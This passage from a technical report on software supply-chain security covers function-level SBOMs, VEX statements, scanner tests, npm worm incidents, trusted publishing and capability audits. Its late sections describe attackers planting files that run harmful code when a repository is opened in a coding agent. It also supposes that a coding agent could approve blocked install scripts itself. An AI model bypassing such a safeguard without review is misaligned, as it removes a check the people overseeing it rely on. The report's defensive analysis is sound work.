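The 72% share of false warnings is close to the 75% that researchers found by hand in the 60 JavaScript projects discussed earlier. But nobody ran the 23 Java projects to check for missed calls, and the algorithm, as published, probably misses some. It looks up each function under the class or interface that declares it and has no step for finding other classes that could supply the code. In the earlier Java example, it could follow a call to `task.run()` to the general declaration of a task, stop there, and never find `ReadTask.run` or the flawed function reached through it. Some of the 105 warnings counted as false may therefore be real.

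CovSBOM handles the 21 unlocated flaws more carefully. Like govulncheck, it keeps the warning when the vulnerable function is unknown.

### Copied, renamed and bundled code

Someone writing a function-level record can't include a package they don't know about. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) point out that official bodies disagree on what a component is. By their reading, a programming language's standard library is a component under the US executive order on SBOMs but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

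One proposed definition of a dependency covers any code from an outside source that is part of the shipped program or runs with it, since all such code can introduce vulnerabilities. This includes code that developers copy into their own files or declare in a manifest, code that a compiler builds into the program, and code that the program loads while running. Reichmann and colleagues tested five popular SBOM tools on six programming languages. The tools were good at finding packages from a manifest but almost entirely missed code that enters during the build or while the program runs.

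Generated code is hard to classify even under this broad definition. Pasting in C's unpacking function adds a component to the application, but if a model generates a near-copy from memorized code, it is unclear whether that code came from outside, and nobody may know that it resembles C. Rasheed and colleagues expect that generating code to avoid a dependency will make hidden copies more common.

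Scanners can also miss vulnerabilities in renamed packages because they look them up by package name. SBOM formats can record that a package is a variant of another, and Rasheed and colleagues tested whether scanners use this information. They gave four scanners SBOMs for an application containing a renamed copy of log4j-api, part of the Log4j logging software. Three of the four reported Log4j's vulnerabilities when an SPDX SBOM named the original package, but none did when a CycloneDX SBOM gave the same information.

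The test used only one renamed package, which was a poor choice for judging how dangerous missed warnings are. Google's revised count of packages affected by Log4Shell left out those that used only log4j-api, so the warnings missed in this test may have been harmless. The test does show that recording where a copy came from does not help if the scanner ignores that field.

### When a VEX statement covers only one path

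A VEX statement applies only to the product it names, not to everything that contains the same vulnerable package. Suppose a later version of B only creates archives, and B's maintainers correctly state that the flaw in C doesn't affect B. A developer or coding agent working on the restore application sees that C is already installed and calls `C.unpack` directly, without adding C to the manifest. The program works, and an SBOM made from the manifest lists C only as a dependency of B. The statement about B is still true, but the application is vulnerable through its own call to C.

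Rasheed and colleagues describe a real case of this undeclared use. A component of a Java BitTorrent library calls a vulnerable function in Guava, a package it receives only through another component.

They built four small Java applications to see what scanners do in this situation. Each used a library that used a vulnerable version of log4j-core, and a VEX statement declared the library unaffected. Three of the applications also used the vulnerable code directly. Without the VEX statement, all three scanners tested gave a warning for every application. The table shows the results with the statement.

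| | Three applications that use the vulnerable code | Application that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Warning | No warning |
| Grype | Warning | Warning |
| CVE-Bin-Tool | Warning | Warning |
| Trivy | No warning | No warning |

Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool check for a statement about the application, so they ignored the one about the library. Trivy matched that statement to log4j-core and removed every warning about the package. Trivy's mistake is worse because it hides three real problems along with the one false alarm.

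A scanner can't get all four cases right if the SBOM doesn't show the application's own call to the vulnerable class. Rasheed and colleagues wrote a program that reads the compiled code and adds links for such calls to the SBOM, along with where each call occurs and the method of analysis. It found the missing link in the application that named the class explicitly and added no false link to the unaffected application. It missed the two applications that reached the class through an interface or by reflection, so a supplier using the program would still have to declare that its record might be incomplete.

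### The cost of keeping and sharing records

Function-level records take up much more space than package lists. CovSBOM made SBOMs 11.5 times as large on average, and the largest grew from 467 kilobytes to about 15 megabytes. This is trivial for one application, but a large company may keep SBOMs for thousands of releases, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years. CovSBOM can instead store its results elsewhere and put only a link in the SBOM. The supplier can then update the results without changing the SBOM, but customers need a way to tell which version of the results belongs to their copy.

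The analysis takes little computing time. CovSBOM analysed 20 of the 23 projects in a minute or less, and the largest, with 240 dependencies, took five minutes. The supplier has to repeat the analysis for every release, but this is practical in an automated build. Looking up the flawed functions by hand, as Zhao and colleagues did, is far more work, though all users of a package can share the results.

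Suppliers may be most reluctant to disclose how their software works. CovSBOM's records contain file names, line numbers and the exact piece of the application's code that makes each call. An attacker could use them to see which vulnerable functions an application reaches. A supplier could instead publish only a list of the open-source functions its software calls. Customers could still check new advisories against this list, but they would have to trust the supplier's analysis. A VEX statement discloses even less, but the supplier has to write a new one for each vulnerability.

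### A score for ranking functions

Records for a large application may list thousands of functions, too many to review by hand. *Hidden Amplifiers*, a paper from July 2026, proposes a score for deciding which to examine first. It combines how important a function is within its package with how widely other projects use that package:

score = code-level risk × log₁₀(dependents + 1)

code-level risk = complexity × centrality × reach × change factor

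Complexity measures the number of different routes through the function's code. Centrality measures how often the function lies on the shortest call path between two other functions in the package, and reach is the number of functions it can call, directly or through other functions. The change factor rises with the number of recent edits. Dependents are the packages that rely on the function's package, directly or indirectly. The logarithm keeps packages with a million dependents from dominating the ranking.

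The function `readStream` in the npm package raw-body has a code-level risk of 8.33, and raw-body has 63,898 dependents:

8.33 × log₁₀(63,899) ≈ 8.33 × 4.81 ≈ 40.0

This is the highest score in the dependency tree of Express, a popular web framework.

| Package | Function | Dependents | log₁₀(dependents + 1) | Code-level risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw-body | `readStream` | 63,898 | 4.81 | 8.33 | 40.0 |
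| type-is | `typeis` | 59,995 | 4.78 | 5.87 | 28.0 |
| router | `next` | 57,674 | 4.76 | 4.48 | 21.3 |
| proxy-addr | `compile` | 261,831 | 5.42 | 3.93 | 21.3 |
| proxy-addr | `alladdrs` | 261,831 | 5.42 | 2.91 | 15.8 |

Leaving out the number of dependents would not change the order of the five functions. Proxy-addr has 4.5 times as many dependents as router, but because of the logarithm this raises the score by only 14%. Across all packages studied, including the number of dependents changed the position of 24.5% of the functions.

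*Hidden Amplifiers* tested the rankings on ten packages with known vulnerabilities in their dependency trees. Precision here is the share of top-ranked functions that belong to a package with a documented vulnerability.

| Ranking by | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Code-level risk only | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Dependents only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

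The full score never did better than code-level risk alone. With only ten packages, the small differences could be chance, but they give no reason to include dependents in the score. The paper argues that the full score is still needed to compare functions from different packages because code-level risk cannot do so. But the test already made such comparisons, since each dependency tree contains many packages.

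The test is also lenient, because it counts any function in a vulnerable package as a success, even one unrelated to the flaw. When only the flawed functions counted, precision in the top five was 0.029, so only about one in 35 of the functions an auditor would read first was flawed.

The formula causes part of the problem. Package C's `unpack` calls no other function in the example, so its reach is zero, which makes its score zero however many projects use C. The researchers' program may set a minimum that the published formula lacks. The formula also counts dependents for the whole package, so `C.pack` and `C.unpack` get the same multiplier even if every project uses one and none uses the other.

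The paper also defines a hidden amplifier as a package with fewer than 50 functions but more than 50,000 dependents. Of the 50 packages studied, 12 met this definition, though the researchers had deliberately included many widely used ones. The most extreme is inherits, which has three functions, 23 lines of code and almost 1.2 million dependents. Its score is only about 12.1, lower than any in the Express table, so the ranking does little to highlight the packages the paper warns about.

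The paper uses ms, a small npm package for converting time values, as evidence that such packages deserve attention. In 2017 somebody found that specially written text could make its main function run for an extremely long time. The researchers estimate that ms had about 73,000 dependents then, enough to qualify as a hidden amplifier before anyone knew of the flaw. But they chose ms because they already knew about the flaw, and they did not count how many similar packages never had a serious one.

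The definition can still help a registry decide which packages to review first, because applying it requires no vulnerability record and hardly any analysis. A package with three functions takes minutes to read, and a flaw or malicious change in it could reach a million other packages.

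## Malicious packages and audits of what functions can do

Reachability analysis needs a known flaw to look for. A malicious package may have no known flaw, and its harmful code may run even if the application never calls the package.

### Code that runs before any call

Suppose an attacker takes over package C and publishes version 3.2.7. The new version works as before, but it also copies passwords and access keys from any machine it runs on. B's version range for C, `^3.0.0`, allows 3.2.7, so a new project gets it the same day. The attacker can put the harmful code in three places.

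| Location of the harmful code | Restore application | Export application |
|---|---|---|
| A script that runs during installation | Runs on the developer's machine or build server | Runs there too |
| C's main file, outside any function | Runs when the application loads C | Runs when the application loads C |
| The function `unpack` | Runs when a user uploads an archive | Never runs |

Reachability analysis distinguishes the two applications only in the last row. An attacker has little reason to choose the location in that row, since the other two reach more victims.

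The audit algorithm described earlier would print nothing about C 3.2.7, because it checks a list of advisories and nobody has written one for this release yet. When an advisory appears, it will probably list only the affected versions and not specific functions, since the whole release is untrustworthy. A careful tool then keeps the package-level warning. A supplier who declared the export application "not affected" because it never unpacks archives could be badly wrong.

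### A worm with valid provenance

On 28 August 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, an npm package with about 671,000 downloads a month. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) reports that the project's automated release process ran code from a stranger's proposed change while it had permission to publish, and that this code published the malicious versions without the attacker stealing the maintainer's npm login.

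Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the malicious code runs during installation, collects cloud credentials and republishes itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI. SafeDep had not fully decoded the code when it published its account, so it did not draw a conclusion about the attacker's final aim.

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten malicious versions had valid provenance, a signed record of the repository and build process that a package came from. The record was accurate because the versions did come from the project's own release process.

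The attacker released versions in the 0.5, 1.6, 2.2 and 3.0 series, so even a project with an old range such as `^1.6.0` could receive one. The first appeared just after 20:00 UTC. Somebody reported the attack publicly 18 minutes later, and the attacker then published five more versions. All ten were gone from npm by about 23:11. OSV's *MAL-2026-15494* (2026), the public record of the attack, dates from 22:59, so a scanner that relied on OSV had nothing to match until about 12 minutes before the versions were all gone. The record is still useful for finding machines that installed the package earlier.

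A similar attack in May hit TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. An outside researcher reported the attack less than half an hour after the last release, according to the maintainers' account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*. The maintainers attribute the quick detection partly to luck, because the harmful code broke the project's tests and so was easier to notice.

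TanStack's maintainers could not withdraw most of the malicious versions themselves, because npm does not allow this once other packages depend on a package. They had to ask npm to remove the files, so people could still install them for hours longer. One victim was the software company Grafana Labs. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion was limited to its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems. The malicious versions later received a CVE identifier, which GitLab lists in its advisory, so SCA tools can now flag them.

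### What trusted publishing checks

These attackers misused trusted publishing, a feature that lets a project's automated release process publish a package without a stored password. It was meant to make stolen npm passwords less useful. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), npm checks that the release's organisation, repository and build file name match the values the maintainers have set. Maintainers can also require a named environment, in which GitHub enforces extra rules. npm does not check the branch, the line of development the code came from. PyPI's version works the same way.

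On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages. The attacker controlled a maintainer's GitHub account but could not directly change the project's protected main branch, so they created temporary branches, some lasting only a second, and added a fake build file with the expected name to each. npm accepted the releases. The provenance of one release still names the temporary branch, but a user who checked only the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

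BoostSecurity recommends allowing releases only from protected branches and checking the branch in the provenance. These measures would probably have stopped the Red Hat attack but not the TanStack attack, where the harmful code ran inside the real release process on the main branch. BoostSecurity calls its findings preliminary, and it inferred Red Hat's npm settings from the fact that the releases succeeded.

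Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a second weakness, which was that npm identified repositories by name instead of by a permanent number. Names can pass to new owners. In April, GitHub (2026) had described this danger for cloud services, where the new owner of a recycled name could gain access meant for the old one. GitHub fixed the npm weakness on 2 October, almost four months after the security company Bloom reported it. Bloom found that more than 1,500 packages were open to the attack, but this figure does not show how many were taken over.

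Staged publishing deals with more of these cases by holding a release until a maintainer manually approves it with a second login factor. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer can approve it only after a malware scan has finished. Staging is the default for settings created after 3 September 2026, according to npm's *Trusted publishers* documentation. Older settings keep working as before, so the change protects existing projects only if their maintainers act. A hurried maintainer may also approve a release without looking at what changed.

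Attacks of this kind continued in the autumn. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package that had valid provenance from trusted publishing.

### The part played by coding agents

In the Red Hat case, the attacker also targeted coding agents. BoostSecurity found that the attacker had added files to several branches of the repository. These files would start harmful code when someone opened the project in Claude Code or the editor VS Code. Removing the malicious packages from npm leaves these files in the repository, so a developer has to inspect them before opening an untrusted copy of the project.

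*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google's researchers have observed a criminal group's malware hiding files in the project folders that coding assistants use. The group also collects login details for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

The name "claude" also appears in the TanStack attack, but only because the attacker falsely listed it as the author of a malicious change. TanStack's maintainers say that Anthropic's Claude was not involved.

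The evidence that agents spread such packages by installing them is weaker. Google's researchers think that faster development with AI has "likely" led people to examine packages less closely, but they did not measure this. Bloom reports that it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages open to the repository-name attack. Adebayo describes that package as vulnerable to takeover, which does not mean it was malicious.

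Bloom, which sells protection against the risks of agents installing packages, also estimates that agents install about 70 a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Bloom's statement that developer machines see two to three direct installations a day, or only 60 to 90 a month. The two figures fit if the daily one is per agent, since Bloom finds five or more agents on some of these machines.

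SafeDep, BoostSecurity and TanStack do not report any agent installing one of the malicious releases, but it could easily happen. In the tests of YUL described earlier, agents usually added Python packages with a command that fetches the newest release. Such a command would install a malicious release if it ran in the hours before that release was removed.

### Tracing what a package can do

An auditor can look for capabilities instead of known flaws. A capability is a sensitive operation that code can perform, such as reading files, opening network connections or starting other programs. *What's in a Package?*, by Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues, presents a method for finding the capabilities of Java packages. Its main example of why this is useful is Log4Shell, a flaw in a network lookup feature that Log4j's maintainers had added in 2013. Most developers did not know that their logging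 package had this feature.

The researchers first compiled a list of 227 sensitive functions from Java's documentation, the fixes for 255 CVEs and standard examples of common weaknesses. To test the list, they compared it with 11 functions that at least four earlier studies had classed as sensitive. The list already included nine of them, and the researchers then added a tenth.

Next, they built a call graph for each package with class hierarchy analysis (CHA), joined it to the graphs of its dependencies, and used breadth-first search to look for paths to the sensitive functions. This is nearly the same procedure as a reachability audit, but it does not need an advisory because the targets are Java's own functions for files, networks and processes.

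Rahman and colleagues report the results at four levels of detail. The last column shows how each level counts the package guice, which calls the same logging function 35 times.

| Level | What it counts | guice's 35 logging calls |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Files, network and processes | 1 of 3 |
| Capability | Narrower abilities, such as reading files or opening sockets | 1 of 15 |
| Function | Different functions from the list | 1 of 227 |
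| Call | Individual calls in the graph | 35 |

The sample consisted of 45 popular packages in 4,183 versions. With their dependencies, it grew to 1,210 packages in 30,772 versions. About half of these versions (50.2%) contained no sensitive calls of their own, and only 2.6% used more than ten capabilities.

Dependencies account for most of the sensitive calls. The average version of a popular package made 72 such calls in its own code and another 168 through its dependencies. The web package spring-boot-starter-web makes none itself because it mainly brings in other packages, so a developer who checked only that package would learn nothing about their code.

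Packages that do similar jobs can differ greatly. These five all help Java programs create objects and connect them to each other.

| Package | Sensitive functions | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| dagger | 0 | 0 |
| jakarta.inject-api | 0 | 0 |
| guice | 22 | 6 |
| spring-beans | 40 | 7 |
| spring-context | 53 | 10 |

This does not make dagger safer than spring-context. spring-context has more features, and 368 of its 429 sensitive calls are for reflection, which frameworks use to create objects. However, a developer who needs only the basic functionality could choose dagger and have less code to watch.

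False edges in the call graph have little effect on this method's results. Switching from CHA to the more precise rapid type analysis removed about 39% of the calls, but only about 3% of the links between a package and a sensitive function. Programs mostly call these functions directly, so the analysis has few chances to add a false link. A second analysis tool also ranked the packages in almost the same order. The main tool belongs to Endor Labs, which employs one of the researchers.

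The study also surveyed 110 developers who maintain projects that use these packages. Of the respondents, 44.6% said they would consider capability information when choosing a dependency, while 41.8% said it would not have changed their decision. Only 1.4% of the developers contacted took part, so their views may not be typical. One respondent was surprised that jackson-core, which reads and writes JSON data, could interact with the network.

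### An update to a date parser

Capabilities are most useful for judging an update, because the old version shows what the package needed before. Suppose an application uses a package called date-parser, which turns text such as "5 March" into a date. Version 2.3.0 uses no sensitive functions. In version 2.3.1, new code runs when the application loads the package. It reads the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords, and sends them to a server. A comparison of the two versions might print:

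```
date-parser            2.3.0    2.3.1
resources              0        2     files, network
capabilities           0        2     read environment, open connection
sensitive functions    0        2
calls                  0        2

new path: code run on loading -> refreshZones -> open connection
```

Environment variables appear under "files" because Rahman and colleagues group them there. The other checks can report much less on the day of the release.

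| Check | What it looks for | Result for 2.3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version check | An advisory that covers 2.3.1 | No warning |
| Reachability check | A path to a function linked to an advisory | No function to search for |
| Capability comparison | Sensitive functions that the old version did not use | New access to the environment and network |

The comparison does not prove an attack, because date-parser's maintainers may have added a feature that downloads new time zone rules. But the reviewer now has to read only `refreshZones` and the code that calls it. If that code sends environment variables to a server, that would be hard to explain as part of reading dates.

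The result would be less clear for a package that already uses the network. Rahman and colleagues counted 88 sensitive calls in httpclient5, which makes web requests. If an update to such a package sent stolen data through its existing connection code, the resources and capabilities might stay the same, and the number of calls might rise by one or not at all. Ordinary updates also change the number of calls, so a reviewer would have little reason to suspect the malicious one.

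Nobody has shown how well such comparisons work in practice. Rahman and colleagues suggest comparing versions but leave it to future research to test whether this would identify malicious updates. It is also unclear how many harmless updates gain a capability, which determines how much work reviewers would have.

### Where capability audits fall short

Many packages have good reasons for broad access. Of the 34 packages that Rahman and colleagues compared most closely, 28 used reflection. Reflection is the most common capability in the study and also one of the best ways to hide others, because a program can use it to call a network function whose name appears nowhere in the code. The count includes the reflection call but misses the network call made through it.

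The analysis can also miss calls to code that the packages don't include. Web applications, for example, often get their web functions from the server they run on. When Rahman and colleagues included dependencies, the number of sensitive web calls they counted fell from about 15,000 to 4,400, because their tool dropped calls for which it found no matching code. Compiled code in another language raises the same problem.

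Attackers can make their code unreadable. The August worm's main file was a single line of several megabytes, hidden under several layers of encoding, so a search for the names of network functions might have found none. But the release was easy to spot by comparing versions. SafeDep found that a malicious version had two new files, a new installation script and a size of 6.4 megabytes, up from 232 kilobytes in the last clean version. A comparison of capabilities should therefore also cover installation scripts, code that runs on loading and files the tool can't read. An audit that starts only from a package's public functions would miss the worm.

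Capability audits also can't replace checks for accidental flaws. C's original flaw would not stand out in one, because a package that unpacks archives has to write files. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the vulnerable functions contained a direct sensitive call in only about half of the affected package versions.

Google's Capslock reports the capabilities of Go packages. For Rust, Cargo Scan points reviewers to functions that could have dangerous effects, so they don't have to read the whole package. Another Rust tool, cargo-vet, records which versions people have reviewed. Teams can share these records and review only the changes since the last approved version, but they then depend on the quality of the earlier reviews.

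A program can also limit what its packages can do at runtime. Rahman and colleagues suggest this for packages with capabilities they don't need, and name ZTD-Java as one system that can do it. Such a limit could stop the malicious date-parser even if its code were unreadable, because the code would still have to open a network connection. It would not help if the harmful code ran during installation, before the application and its limits had started. It also cannot separate good from bad uses of an allowed capability, and rules that are too strict may break a rarely used feature.

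### Blocking install scripts and waiting

Almost every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation, according to Socket, which sells security tools. This is the main argument for blocking install scripts, as npm 12 does. That version came out on 8 July 2026, according to the blog coderbyheart. Robert notes that pnpm, a rival package manager, started blocking install scripts about 18 months earlier.

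Sources disagree about whether blocking scripts would have stopped the August worm. SafeDep warns that one of the worm's triggers works even when a developer has turned off install scripts. The trigger makes npm build native code even though the package declares no script for it. But GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says npm 12 blocks this kind of build, so the warning probably applies only to older versions and other package managers. npm 12 would probably also have stopped the TanStack worm, which relied on a script in a dependency fetched directly from GitHub. By default, npm 12 blocks both such dependencies and their scripts.

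Developers can still approve exceptions. npm stores these approvals in the project's manifest and ends each installation with a list of the scripts it skipped. If a package doesn't work, a coding agent could run the approval command itself, which would defeat the purpose of blocking scripts unless a person reviews the change.

Attackers can also respond by moving the harmful code to a package's main file, where it would run when a developer starts the application or its tests. A build server that only installs packages would not run it, which still limits the damage somewhat.

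A waiting period protects against harmful code anywhere in a package, provided someone discovers it before the wait ends. The August versions were available for about three hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided all of them. Attacks can still be discovered if everybody waits, because outside researchers, who reported the TanStack attack, can inspect a new release before it has victims. But if everybody waits, an attack with no obvious signs, such as a back door that stays inactive for weeks, is more likely to go unnoticed.

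Waiting to install new releases delays security fixes, but this matters little for most vulnerabilities because attackers typically take weeks or months to exploit them, according to VulnCheck's figures. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, developers should be able to skip the wait for the release that fixes it, preferably after comparing that release with the version they have.
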